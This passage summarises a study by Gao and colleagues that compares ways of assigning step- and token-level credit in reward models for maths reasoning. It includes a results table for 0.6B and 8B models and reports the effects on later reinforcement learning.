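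Gao and colleagues compared their method with four others. The first uses log-ratios from direct preference optimization. The second, from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), fits the sum of the log-ratios to a right-or-wrong label for each answer. (That paper found that adding labels for individual steps brought no further improvement, and *AgentRM* (2025) uses the same kind of log-ratio to reward an agent's steps.) The third, from *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025), uses a separate model to learn token-level Q-values from preferences. The fourth is EndoRM, a reward model. The table shows how accurate the answers were when each method picked the best of several, and each method's F1 score, out of 100, for locating faulty steps.

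| Method | Picking answers, 0.6B model | Finding faulty steps, 0.6B | Picking answers, 8B model | Finding faulty steps, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimization | 26.3 | 27.8 | 46.7 | 42.4 |
| Log-ratios fitted to labels | 25.1 | 25.4 | 46.7 | 42.2 |
| Separate token-level Q-values | 27.1 | 38.2 | 47.3 | 45.3 |
| EndoRM | 21.2 | 30.6 | 40.5 | 30.8 |
| Success predicted from every partial solution | 28.1 | 39.1 | 46.8 | 45.6 |

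With the 8-billion-parameter model, all the methods except EndoRM were almost equally good at picking answers, but their scores for finding faulty steps differed by more than three points, as one would expect if they had learned similar totals but divided them differently among the steps. However, the solutions with faulty steps had a different format from the training data, so poor generalisation may explain some of the gap. Even without step labels, the separate Q-values did nearly as well as the new method, which suggests that the design of the learner can matter as much as the kind of label.

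The source of token credit also affected later training. With the smaller model, reinforcement learning on the final verdict alone reached an average accuracy of 14.5 percent on five sets of maths problems. Adding token credit from direct preference optimization lowered this to 14.0 percent, while adding credit from predicted success raised it to 16.3 percent. With the larger model, the figures were 33.5, 34.3 and 36.3 percent, in the same order.
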